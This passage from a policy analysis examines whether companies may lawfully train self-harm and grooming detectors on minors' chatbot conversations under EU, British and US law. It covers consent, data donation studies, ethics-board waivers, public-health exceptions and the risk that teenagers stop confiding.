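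Many companies that train AI rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis in Article 6. It lets a company use personal data without consent if the use is necessary for a legitimate aim and the person's interests do not outweigh that aim. Preventing suicide is clearly a legitimate aim, but a company that uses health data needs an exception under Article 9 as well as a basis under Article 6, and legitimate interest is not one of those exceptions.

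Most of the exceptions do not fit. The teenager has not "manifestly made public" a private chat, and the exception for health care requires staff bound by professional secrecy. Explicit consent could work if it is valid. The exceptions for scientific research, public health and substantial public interest could also work, but they need a basis in EU or national law.

The exception for "vital interests" covers protecting another person's life as well as the writer's, but only when the writer is physically or legally unable to consent. It might justify calling an ambulance for a teenager in immediate danger. Retraining is different because nobody can identify the person it would save. In the Meta case, the court rejected the idea that a social network could invoke its users' vital interests under the similar provision in Article 6 in the abstract, as a general precaution.

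Article 9 also complicates live detection. When Facebook began scanning posts for signs of suicide risk in 2017, it left out the EU. Live scoring is easier to defend than retraining because it may help the person who wrote the message, but it still needs an exception under Article 9.

The GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, although some member states do. A company could therefore have more freedom to test its detector on the conversations of a child who died by suicide. But those conversations may contain information about living friends and relatives, and a decent company would ask the family first.

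### Extra protection for children

Recital 38 states that children deserve specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks. The legitimate interest provision reflects this by requiring a company to weigh its aim against the person's interests, "in particular where the data subject is a child". The same safety aim could therefore justify using an adult's conversation but not a teenager's.

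Under Article 17, people can also ask an online service to erase data it collected from them as children, even after they have grown up. The 15-year-old could ask the company at 19 to delete the conversation. Whether she could also make it retrain the detector depends on whether the detector still contains her personal data.

### When is a trained detector anonymous?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case. According to a summary on Mondaq, a model is anonymous only if the chances of extracting personal data from it and of obtaining them by querying it are both insignificant. Regulators consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

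A detector has a better chance than a chatbot of passing the test for anonymity, but its scores can still reveal which conversations the company trained it on. The company could check for this by attacking its own detector. If the attack cannot distinguish training conversations from similar ones, the claim of anonymity is much stronger. The company should also protect the model file, since an attacker who steals it can look for information that the scores don't reveal.

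If the detector is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, and the company can keep it after deleting the conversations. The GDPR still applies to the users' messages that the detector scores. If the detector is not anonymous, the company also needs a legal basis for as long as it keeps the detector.

The opinion allows regulators to fine a company that trained a detector unlawfully, or to order it to erase the training data or even the model. Making the detector anonymous afterward does not excuse the violation, but if the detector is truly anonymous, the violation should not make running it unlawful. This is less severe than the American orders to destroy algorithms, and it could spare teenagers a sudden gap in protection.

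In its opinion, the EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can sometimes justify training AI, but it expressly left aside Article 9 and the compatibility of purposes, the two biggest obstacles for a self-harm detector. The opinion therefore doesn't give companies permission to train on teenagers' disclosures.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. In 2025, it fined Luka €5 million. The authority found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for its processing and had no effective age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors. It also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the underlying model. The fine concerned the ordinary running of the service, so it does not settle whether a company may train a safety detector, but it suggests that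 regulators will expect a company to have identified its legal basis before it starts.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part that amends the EU's AI Act, mainly by postponing deadlines, has been in force since July 2026. The part that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission wanted a new Article 88c to state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, resisted at first. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described a draft from April 2026 that rejected Article 88c. But on 21 October, the Council adopted a negotiating position that includes a similar provision, now called Article 88bis.

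People disagree about how much this would change. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that companies would automatically be assumed to have an overriding interest. Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because the legal basis the new article refers to requires it. Cornelißen's interpretation seems more natural, though noyb may be right that companies would treat the article as permission. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) records that teachers' unions objected to an earlier version on behalf of students.

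For self-harm detectors, Article 9 matters more than this dispute. The Council's position adds an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training incidentally, but a company may not collect them deliberately. If it finds sensitive data, it must delete them. If that is technically impossible, it must keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

The exception would help a company whose general chatbot had incidentally collected a few medical details, but not one that trains a self-harm detector, because the disclosures are what the detector is trained to recognise. The preamble to a 21 May draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) stated that the exception should not apply where the sensitive data are necessary for the purpose, and that it should not cover sensitive data collected through prompts. Even if the final law allowed data from prompts,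 a detector's training examples would not be incidental.

Another possible route in the same draft is the AI Act's rules on using sensitive data to find and correct bias. A company could argue that a detector that misses more teenagers than adults is biased against teenagers. The argument has some appeal, but the AI Act originally allowed this use only for high-risk systems, and only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. As in California, a company would first have to show that the alternatives are inadequate.

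The Council's position also adds a rule on pseudonymised data, in which a company has replaced names and other direct identifiers. Such data would not count as personal data for an outside recipient who cannot identify the people in it. Removing names would not be enough, as with de-identified conversations in California. A university that could not identify the teenagers might therefore be able to train a detector on their conversations without falling under the GDPR. The chatbot company would still need permission to prepare and send the conversations, and a contractor working on its behalf would still be covered by the GDPR.

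None of this will become law soon. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and the institutions can negotiate a final text only after that.

### Safeguarding under British law

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further for child safety. Its list of "recognised legitimate interests" includes safeguarding vulnerable people, a group that covers everyone under 18. A company relying on this list does not have to weigh its aim against the person's interests, but it must still show that using the data is necessary. The Act also lists safeguarding among the purposes that automatically count as compatible with the one the data was collected for.

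Live detection easily counts as safeguarding in the ordinary sense of the word. If a detector flags the 15-year-old's message and the company alerts someone who can help her, the company is protecting a vulnerable person.

Retraining could also count as safeguarding, because the Act's definition includes protecting a type of individual as well as a particular one, and "teenagers at risk of self-harm" might qualify as a type. This answers the objection that retraining helps nobody in particular, which is a serious problem for a company in the EU. The argument then depends on necessity, as it does under Adam's Law.

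A company that cannot show necessity can still try to meet the ordinary compatibility test, which uses much the same factors in Britain as in the EU. But under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Act, processing is not lawful merely because it is compatible with the original purpose.

Britain has also kept Article 9, and a recognised legitimate interest does not satisfy it. The Data Protection Act 2018 has a safeguarding exception for sensitive data, which also covers protecting a type of individual. But the use must be necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, and the company must have a good reason for not obtaining consent: the person is unable to give it, the company has no reasonable way to ask, or asking would undermine the protection.

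A chatbot company would struggle to meet that last condition, because it has an account for the 15-year-old and can message her at any time. Asking a distressed teenager for permission to keep her words could scare her away from help. That is a good reason not to ask during the crisis, but a weaker reason not to ask her a few weeks later, or not to ask all users when they sign up.

The British rules therefore probably allow live detection and leave limited room for retraining on children's conversations. To retrain, a company would need evidence that detectors built with substitute data miss more children, and a convincing explanation of why it could not ask permission. It would also have to take account of children's need for greater protection when designing the service, a duty that the 2025 Act strengthened.

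## Could minors and parents be asked, or consent be waived?

A company that wants to train on minors' conversations could ask for permission. Valid consent would meet European law's Article 9 exception, COPPA's parental consent requirement for children under 13, and Washington's health-data act. Relying on consent would also change which conversations the company gets, because the families who agree may differ from those who refuse.

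### Who has to agree?

Under the GDPR, an online service that relies on consent needs a parent's authorisation for a child under 16. Member states can lower that age to 13, and Britain uses 13. Researchers usually get the teenager's "assent" as well as a parent's permission. Assent is the teenager's own agreement, which is not legally sufficient by itself. Requiring both stops a parent from sharing a teenager's private information against her will, and a researcher from persuading her to agree to something she doesn't understand.

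Asking a parent can put a child in danger. Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that her stepfather hits her. If the company emails her mother for permission to train on a conversation that its abuse detector flagged, the email reveals that she disclosed abuse. A boy who has told only the chatbot that he is gay runs a similar risk.

A company can avoid singling anyone out by asking every family for consent at sign-up, but the stepfather may still be the one who answers, and he has good reason to refuse. Even in ordinary families, teenagers may not want a parent involved. In interviews for *Understanding Teenage Perceptions and Configurations of Privacy on Instagram* (2022), many teenagers named parents or other authority figures as a direct threat to their privacy, and five used the app's settings to keep adults out of parts of their accounts.

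Under Recital 38 of the GDPR, counselling and prevention services offered directly to a child should not need a parent's consent. A youth helpline could probably rely on this, but a chatbot that mostly helps with homework probably could not.

Another option is to wait until the minor is an adult. A 19-year-old can consent on her own to share what she wrote at 15, and by then she may have left home. But the slang in the conversation will be four years out of date, and she must still have a copy.

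### Who says yes?

The service described earlier has a million weekly users, 1,500 of them at risk. If 20% of all users consent to training, and at-risk users consent at the same rate, the company gets 300 at-risk cases. If only 8% of at-risk users consent while the overall rate stays at 20%, it gets 120. Prevalence among the 200,000 consenting users is then 0.06% instead of 0.15%, so a company that estimated prevalence from this group would get less than half the true figure.

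A service with a billion users would still collect plenty of cases, 120,000 a week, but it would have no examples of the kinds of distress that nobody shared. Suppose that 300 of the 1,500 at-risk users are hiding their distress from their parents, and that none of them consent. A detector trained on the others might have a recall of 90% for users like them and 60% for the 300. Its overall recall would be 84%, and it would miss 240 people a week instead of 150. If the company also tested the detector on consenting users, it would measure a recall of 90% and wouldn't detect the lower recall for the 300.

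The bias can also go in the opposite direction. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), researchers asked users of the companion service Character.AI to donate their chats, and 237 did. Users with higher well-being were less likely to donate, while those who disclosed more about themselves to the chatbot were more likely to. At-risk users might therefore consent more often than others, although a parent's veto could reverse that among minors.

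The researchers corrected for this with a statistical model that estimates how likely each person was to donate, based on their survey answers. A company could give more weight to consenting users who resemble those who refused. Weighting works when a group is scarce in the data, but it can't supply a kind of conversation that is missing. The company could at least look for such a gap, without anyone reading a conversation, by comparing how often its live detector flags users who consented and users who refused. That comparison would leave out everyone the detector misses.

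### What if someone changes their mind?

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. Hanson warns that under laws like Vermont's H 814, people who use AI for mental health support may withhold or revoke consent, which would leave out the data that matters most for detecting self-harm.

If a teenager withdraws consent after training, the company can delete her conversation at once, but the detector has already learned from it. The simplest remedy is to train the next version without it. Detectors can be far smaller than chatbots, so a company could retrain one from scratch every few months and promise that no withdrawn conversation will influence it for longer than that. European law may require such retraining if the detector is not anonymous.

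A single withdrawal hardly affects recall, but many would make it harder to measure. If the company measures 90% recall on 120 at-risk cases, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. If half of those users withdraw, the margin grows to about eight. The company could then no longer tell a detector with 90% recall from one with 85%, which would miss 75 more people a week.

### What has data donation achieved?

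In data donation, people give researchers their own messages with informed consent. The largest project of this kind on teenagers' online safety began in 2020, when American researchers asked people aged 13 to 21 for their private Instagram conversations. By mid-2022 they had more than seven million messages from 195 accounts, according to *Unfiltered* (2025).

In *Instagram Data Donation*, Razi, AlSoubai and colleagues (2022) describe recruiting donors by advertising on social media and contacting more than 650 youth organisations. Donors had to live in the United States, speak English and have used Instagram as teenagers. They also needed to have exchanged messages with at least 15 people and had at least two conversations that made them or someone else feel uncomfortable or unsafe. Donors under 18 needed a parent's consent and gave their own assent. For a $50 gift card, each donor downloaded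 a copy of their data, uploaded it to the researchers' website and marked every conversation as safe or unsafe.

Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Casual From Critical*, trained detectors on the part of this collection that mentioned suicide or self-harm. That part came from 151 donors, and an earlier team had divided it into 2,019 stretches of conversation, each on one topic, and sorted them into three categories. The paper's table lists 498 stretches as "self" (personal disclosures), 259 as "other" (talk about somebody else's experiences) and 1,262 as "hyperbole" (jokes and exaggeration). The paper's text swaps the "self" and "hyperbole" figures, but the message counts fit the table better.

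Qadir and colleagues compared ten models. The best was DistilBERT, a small language model, which picked out messages containing self-harm language with 99% precision and 98% recall. When the researchers removed the telltale keywords, precision fell to 80% but recall only to 95%. Telling the three categories apart was harder:

| Category | Precision, single message | Recall, single message | Precision, longer stretch | Recall, longer stretch |
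|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | 86% | 73% | 83% | 79% |
| Other | 86% | 78% | 90% | 95% |
| Hyperbole | 90% | 97% | 94% | 94% |

The model had the lowest recall on personal disclosures, which matter most. Even with the surrounding messages, it missed about one in five. In 39 of the 83 mistakes that Qadir and colleagues list, the model treated a personal disclosure as a joke. Context often helped because friends' replies showed whether they were alarmed or laughing.

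The precision figures would not hold on a live service. About a quarter of the labelled stretches were personal disclosures, so the longer-stretch results imply a false-positive rate of about 5%. If only one stretch in twenty were a personal disclosure, the same model's precision would fall from 83% to about 44%. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Annotators agreed well on whether a conversation concerned self-harm, but nobody measured how consistently they sorted conversations into the three categories.

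Some groups were largely or wholly missing. Only 30 of the 151 donors were male, and male donors joked about self-harm more than expected, so the model had data from few boys for learning to tell their jokes from disclosures. The 15-contact rule excluded the most isolated teenagers, although isolation is a warning sign. The researchers also told donors that the research team had to report suspected child abuse to the authorities. Telling them was honest and legally necessary, but it may have deterred teenagers who were being abused at home.

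Requiring parental consent did not keep out everyone who might have had something to hide from their parents. Razi and colleagues report that 29% of the first 150 donors were bisexual and 11% were homosexual. Some donors were over 18 and didn't need a parent's permission, so these figures don't measure how many younger teenagers stayed away.

Researchers can also seek out missing groups. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) drew on a study that found adolescents through depression and suicide-risk screening at doctors' practices and recruited extra participants at high risk. Of the 237 adolescents in its questionnaire records, 103 donated Instagram messages. They also answered questions about their lives, so the researchers could check a model's inferences against the participants' own reports. One model inferred from friends' kind replies that a participant felt supported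 and predicted a score of 3.8, but the participant's own answers came to 0. Researchers who use conversations without contacting the writers can't make this check.

In the 80 Instagram archives that Ding and colleagues analysed, donors had written only 32% of the messages, and the rest came from people who had not joined the study. Experts interviewed for *From "Fail Fast" to "Mature Safely"* (2026) raised the same concern. Chatbot donations mostly avoid this problem because each conversation has only one human author, although a teenager may still write about friends and family. The experts also expected teenagers to distrust data donation, but *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents* reports high engagement in a two-week trial with 358 people aged 13 to 18. Privacy concerns and trust in the researchers strongly affected who took part.

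### Can donated chatbot conversations improve a detector?

For *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 344 conversations with ChatGPT, Character.AI and other chatbots, donated by 11 teenagers and four young adults. Parents gave consent over a video call and confirmed it by email, and the teenagers then chose which parts to share. Yu and colleagues used these conversations and a much larger set of synthetic ones to train a detector for a wide range of risks, including self-harm and grooming.

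Without the donated conversations, the detector's precision fell from 88% to 80%, but its recall fell only from 89% to 88%. Without the synthetic ones, recall dropped to 67%. The donated conversations therefore mainly helped the detector avoid false alarms, perhaps because they contained far more harmless chat. They probably helped more than these figures show, because the researchers had used them to guide the synthetic conversations. The test also favoured a detector trained on synthetic data, because nearly three-quarters of the test examples were synthetic.

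Fifteen donors cannot represent teenagers in general, but a large company could recruit many more. The Instagram project obtained 498 personal disclosures from 195 donors. At that rate, 10,000 disclosures would require about 3,900 donors and $196,000 in gift cards, plus the cost of recruiting the donors and labelling their messages. A company with a billion users could easily afford that, which weakens the argument that it has to use conversations without asking.

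The company wouldn't need to keep the conversations for this purpose. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants used their GDPR right of access to get copies of their chat histories and gave them to the researchers with explicit consent. The same method would work for teenagers whose accounts save their chats, but not for those who delete the conversations they most want to hide.

### When can an ethics board waive consent?

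A waiver would avoid selection bias by including people who would have refused. In the United States, federal rules normally require researchers to get consent, but an ethics board can waive it on five conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019) lists them in paragraph (f)(3). In plain words:

- The study poses no more than minimal risk, roughly that of daily life or a routine examination.
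- Researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably use information that does not identify people.
- The waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Researchers inform participants afterwards, where appropriate.

Suppose a university wants to train a detector on 10,000 teenagers' stored chatbot conversations. The main risk is a leak, which could be devastating, so whether the risk is minimal depends on how secure the data is. The university could follow Ding and colleagues, who ran their models inside a secure system without reading the messages. But that would make labelling difficult, because someone usually has to read a conversation to decide whether the writer is at risk.

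CHOP, a children's hospital in Philadelphia, explains that the practicability condition is met only if the research itself would be impracticable without a waiver. Difficulty in asking for consent is not enough. CHOP expects a thorough justification for waiving consent when the data have yet to be collected, because researchers could ask for consent as they collect them. A chatbot company can message all its users, so the university could not argue that they were impossible to reach. Its best argument would be selection bias. If teenagers who consent differ so much from those who refuse that the detector would fail the second group, a study of consenting teenagers could not answer the research question.

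The university would also have to show why it needed identifiable conversations. Training requires the teenagers' wording but not their names, so a board would expect the university to remove names and then ask whether the remaining text still identified anyone. If the researchers could not readily identify the writers, they might not need a waiver, because the rules exempt some research on data of this kind.

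A waiver would probably harm teenagers' rights if the company had promised never to train on their chats. A letter home informing them afterwards could expose a child, just as a request for permission could. A public notice would be safer, though fewer people would see it.

Ethics boards reach different decisions about waiving consent, so a university might get permission from one board for a study that another would reject. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026) notes that uncertainty about the criteria can lead boards to refuse waivers that the rules would justify, or to grant waivers that the rules would not.

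### Can a board leave out the parents?

A separate rule, section 46.408, covers research with children. For a minimal-risk study, one parent's permission is usually enough, and researchers must also seek assent from children who are old enough to give it. A board can waive both requirements if the study meets the five conditions above.

The board can also waive parental permission alone if asking parents would not be a reasonable way to protect the children, and the rule gives neglected or abused children as an example. The board must substitute another safeguard, such as an independent adult who looks after the child's interests, and the waiver must not conflict with other laws.

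This closely fits a study of teenagers who disclose abuse at home, but it fits self-harm less well, because many parents of self-harming teenagers are supportive and would want to know. A board could still approve it for a study of teenagers who are hiding their distress from their families. The researchers would then ask only the teenagers, which could bring in some of the 300 hidden cases in the earlier example, but not those of teenagers who refused.

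### Why do companies mostly fall outside these rules?

The federal rules mainly cover research that a federal agency conducts or supports, and they define research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that retrains its own detector with its own money usually meets neither condition, so the rules don't require it to get an ethics board's approval.

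In a well-known example from 2012, Facebook changed what nearly 700,000 users saw in their news feeds to study the effect on their moods. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data. When the results caused an outcry in 2014, the journal that published them acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules.

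A waiver removes only the research rules' requirement to get consent, so it would not help a company that those rules don't cover. Such a company could pay a private ethics board to review its plans, and the review might improve them, but the board could not excuse the company from COPPA, Adam's Law or Washington's health-data act.

A university partner could apply to a review board for a waiver of consent for its own study, but the company would still need a legal basis for handing over the conversations. The university could use the conversations to measure how many at-risk teenagers are missed by a detector trained only on conversations shared with consent. If the company wanted the trained detector for its product, the board would have to consider whether the study was mainly research or product development.

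### Does Europe's research exemption reach companies?

The GDPR is more permissive about research. It treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose the data was originally collected for, and lets researchers keep data for longer than usual. Article 9(2)(j) has an exception for health data, so researchers don't necessarily need explicit consent to use it. Recital 159 counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific research, so a company can qualify in principle.

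The exemption in Article 9(2)(j) needs a basis in law. One example is the German provision that lets researchers use health data without consent if the research requires the data and the interest in doing it considerably outweighs the person's interests. Article 89 also requires safeguards, and researchers must avoid identifying people if they can achieve their aim that way. A company would again have to explain why donated or synthetic conversations were not enough.

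To use the exemption, the company would also have to be doing scientific research. A study with a written protocol, ethical review and published results would have a good claim to that, even if a company paid for it. Retraining a detector every month to keep up with slang looks more like maintenance. The exemption could therefore allow a one-off study of conversations from teenagers who would never have consented, to measure how much recall the company loses by relying on those who do. It would be a much weaker basis for training every new version of the detector on the same conversations.

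## Could detector improvement count as public health?

A doctor who diagnoses measles usually has to tell the local health authority, whether or not the patient agrees. Many countries collect cancer diagnoses in the same way. Legislators allow this because some data are useful only if they are nearly complete. If patients could refuse, and those who refused differed from those who agreed, the authority could miss an outbreak or misjudge how deadly a disease was.

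Asking for consent distorted a Canadian stroke registry. Tu and colleagues (2004) report in *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* that participating hospitals enrolled at most about half of eligible patients. About 7% of the enrolled patients died in hospital, compared with about 22% of the others. Teenagers who hide their distress could likewise be missing from a consent-based training set. A public-health exception to consent could include them, but such exceptions normally put an accountable public body in charge and limit what it may do with the data.

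### Can a chatbot company use the existing exceptions?

The main US health privacy rule, issued under a 1996 law known as HIPAA, applies to "covered entities", mostly health insurers, hospitals and doctors. They need a patient's written authorisation for many disclosures. Section 164.512(b), in the eCFR's *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree*, lets them disclose records without it to a public health authority that has legal power to collect the information to prevent or control disease, injury or disability. The US health department, HHS, gives reports of diseases, injuries and deaths as examples.

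A consumer chatbot company is not usually a covered entity, so the restriction this exception lifts would not apply to it. COPPA and Adam's Law do apply, and neither contains such an exception.

The company could instead try to receive data. According to Compliancy Group's *PHI Disclosures to a Public Health Authority*, "public health authority" includes organisations working under contract with a public health agency. If a state health department with legal power to collect the data hired a chatbot company to build a self-harm detector, hospitals could send the company records of teenagers they had treated. Those records would contain doctors' notes, but not what the teenagers had typed in the weeks before treatment.

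Section 164.512(b) also lets a hospital give records to the company responsible for a product regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, to help the company check the product's safety or effectiveness. If a company sold its detector as a regulated medical device, a hospital could tell it about a suicidal teenager whom the detector had missed. Such reports would be valuable, but the company would have to accept medical-device regulation, and permission to receive the hospital's report would not let it train on the teenager's chats.

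Section 46.102(l) of the federal research rules excludes public health surveillance from the definition of research, so the rules on consent and ethics boards do not apply to it. A company could do this work under this exclusion if a public health authority requested or authorised it. The section's examples include tracking increases in injuries from consumer products, and chatbots might count as consumer products.

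However, the exception covers only what the authority needs to identify and investigate health threats. Measuring how often chatbots fail to recognize suicidal teenagers would probably qualify, but building a better detector for a company's own product probably would not. Like a consent waiver, the exception lifts only research rules, which companies mostly don't have to follow.

Article 9(2)(i) of the GDPR allows the use of health data where necessary for reasons of public interest in public health, such as protecting against serious cross-border health threats or ensuring the safety of medical devices. It does not mention public authorities, so a private company can rely on it in principle. But the use needs a basis in EU or national law that includes specific safeguards such as professional secrecy, which means a company cannot decide for itself that its detector serves public health.

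Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 already allows such uses if a health professional takes responsibility for them, or if whoever carries them out owes a legal duty of confidentiality. A company could meet the first condition by putting a psychiatrist in charge of retraining. Unlike the safeguarding exception, this one does not require the company to explain why it could not ask for consent, but the company would still have to show that using real conversations was necessary and served the public interest. A joint project with the National Health Service would be easier to defend than routine retraining for a commercial product.

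### What may companies do with detected child sexual abuse?

The closest precedent is the detection of child sexual abuse material, because companies already search private messages for it without asking the senders. To find known images, a service compares each image's hash (a digital fingerprint) with a database of hashes of verified abuse material. Finding new images or grooming requires a detector that recognises material it has not seen before. Grooming detectors have the most in common with self-harm detectors because they work largely on text.

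In the United States, companies must report apparent abuse material to the CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (REPORT Act, 2024) extended this duty to child sex trafficking and to enticement, a crime that covers much of what people call grooming. It also requires companies to preserve a report's contents for one year, up from 90 days. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *New Minor Safety Obligations for Online Services*, explains that this gives police a more realistic amount of time to request evidence.

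The REPORT Act lets companies keep the contents for more than a year, with no stated maximum, to prevent online child sexual exploitation or reduce its spread. It does not mention training. A company could argue that improving a grooming detector is a way of preventing exploitation, and that Congress must have expected companies to use what they kept.

This argument is fairly good for text, though permission to preserve a conversation is not express permission to train on it. The argument is weaker for images, because possessing abuse images is a crime and companies' legal immunity covers their reporting and preservation duties. COPPA and other privacy laws also still apply.

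EU legislators were much stricter. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, and since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps and webmail. Regulation 2021/1232 gave these services a temporary exemption so they could voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports that Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the exemption in March 2026. It expired on 3 April. The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, had expressed grave concern, as Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported.

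The Parliament and the Council agreed on a replacement in July. Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), a Norwegian guide to the legislation, records that the EU published Regulation 2026/1881 on 28 July. By then, services had gone nearly four months without an exemption. The new exemption lasts until 3 April 2028. The final text (Council of the European Union, 2026) excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

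Like the old regulation, the new one has a closed list of reasons for storing a suspected case. The version in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) allows a service to store one only to:

- report it to the authorities or to a child-protection organisation
- block or suspend the user's account
- create a hash of confirmed abuse material
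- let the user challenge the decision
- answer lawful requests from the police and courts

Training a detector is not on the list. A service must delete the data once it no longer needs them for these purposes, and within 12 months at most. It must promptly delete scanned data that show no suspected abuse. It therefore cannot use the exemption to collect harmless conversations, which a detector needs in order to learn how a groomer's messages differ from an affectionate uncle's.

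Creating a hash improves detection without requiring the service to keep the image, because nobody can turn the hash back into the picture. Grooming detection has no equivalent, because a hash can only recognise another copy of the same image, and grooming conversations are rarely identical.

The regulation nevertheless requires services to keep errors as low as possible and to publish their error rates. A company that needs a better grooming detector to meet this standard has to find its training data elsewhere, for example from volunteers or synthetic conversations.

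Negotiators are still working on permanent rules, and the next round of talks is due on 8 December. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine governments want to let services search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants to allow searches only for known material, and only among specific users. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the Parliament also wants a judge to approve these searches. Under the Parliament's position, services could not run grooming detectors on EU users' messages or train on the results.

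Neither the American nor the European law covers self-harm, and the EU exemption applies only to messages between people, not to conversations with a chatbot. The moral case also differs, because someone who sends abuse images has a weak claim to keep them private from investigators, while a teenager who tells a chatbot that she hurts herself has done nothing wrong and is the person the company is trying to protect.

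### What will California's suicide-prevention office receive?

From 1 July 2027, California will collect data on suicide risk from chatbot companies, but it will not collect conversations. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025) requires each company to report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must give the number of times the company referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. It must also describe the company's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts or actions with users. The reports may not contain personal information, and the office will publish data from them.

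An earlier California Legislature analysis described the bill as requiring independent audits and reports of "non-identifiable suicide-related interactions". The enacted reporting duty is narrower.

Counts of referrals can show a trend, but they are easy to misread. Take the service with a million weekly users, and suppose that every flagged user gets one referral:

| Situation | Referrals in a week | Change |
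|---|---|---|
| Original example | 11,335 | |
| Number of at-risk users doubles | 12,670 | +12% |
| Company lowers the threshold, with no change in users | 21,395 | +89% |

The last row uses the lower threshold described earlier, which doubles the false-positive rate. The count rises far more than when distress doubles, because most people referred are not at risk. An official who saw only the yearly totals could mistake the effect of a software update for a mental health crisis, or overlook a real crisis.

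The office could interpret the counts better if companies also reported changes to their detectors and the share of sampled flags that reviewers confirmed. Separate counts for teenagers would help too, although companies might need to add noise to very small counts to avoid exposing individuals.

A detector has to learn from what people wrote, so even very detailed counts cannot train it. The service in the example would report about 590,000 referrals a year, but that number contains no information about how a 14-year-old hints that she wants to die.

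### Should legislators create a new exception?

Since none of the existing exceptions clearly covers routine retraining, legislators would have to create a new one. The best argument for it is that it would include teenagers who would never consent. In the earlier example, leaving out users who hid their distress from their parents lowered recall from 90% to 84%.

A legislature could require companies to send certain conversations to a health authority, which would decide who could use them. This could benefit small companies with few at-risk users, as well as large ones. The security rules could be modelled on the REPORT Act, which requires contractors that handle abuse images for NCMEC to encrypt the images, minimise how many employees can see them and undergo an independent security audit every year.

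But this collection would be much less complete than a register of measles cases. A doctor who reports measles has already recognised the disease, while a company can report only the conversations it knows are concerning. The authority's collection would therefore also lack the at-risk users whom the detector misses. Finding even 100 of them through random checks would mean reading about 660,000 people's conversations, an extraordinary intrusion when most of those people would be in no danger.

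Hospital records could help find cases the detector missed, with far fewer conversations to read. HIPAA already lets hospitals tell a health authority about teenagers they have treated for self-harm. A new law could let the authority request those teenagers' recent chatbot conversations and check whether the detector had flagged them. The authority would then have examples of missed cases, including some where teenagers had hidden their distress from their parents. However, it would have to match named patients to their chatbot accounts, and it would still miss teenagers who never went to hospital.

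Once a collection like this existed, other people would want to use it. Hospitals take a few drops of blood from almost every American newborn to screen for treatable diseases, often without parents' explicit consent. New Jersey kept leftover samples for up to 23 years. In 2022, a lawsuit by the state's public defender revealed that police had used a subpoena to obtain a child's sample and link the child's father to a 1996 sexual assault. Many people would be glad the police solved the case, but parents had not expected a health test to produce evidence against their families.

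Health privacy law would not necessarily stop the police from obtaining a collection of conversations either. Section 164.512 also lets covered entities give records to the police in response to a warrant, a court order or certain subpoenas, according to the eCFR. Teenagers tell chatbots about drugs, fights and their parents' immigration status. A new law could prohibit police access, but a later legislature could repeal it after a shocking crime.

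### Would teenagers stop confiding?

A detector cannot find at-risk teenagers who have stopped confiding in the chatbot. Suppose that a new exception raised recall from 84% to 90% but led 100 of the 1,500 at-risk users to stop confiding. The improved detector would find 90% of the remaining 1,400, or 1,260 people, the same number the old detector would have found at 84% of the original 1,500. If more than one in fifteen at-risk users stopped confiding, the exception would reduce the number of people found.

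Studies of medical care suggest an effect of this size is possible. Ford and colleagues (1997), in *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*, had 562 high-school students listen to a recording of a doctor's appointment, randomly varying what the doctor said about confidentiality. When the doctor promised it, 46.5% of students were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention it. When the doctor promised it without exceptions, 72% would return for another visit, compared with 62% when the doctor explained its limits.

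Teenagers may react even more strongly when their parents could find out. *Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services* (Reddy et al., 2002) surveyed girls under 18 at family-planning clinics in Wisconsin, asking what they would do if the clinics had to tell their parents they were seeking prescription contraceptives. Of these girls, 59% said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections.

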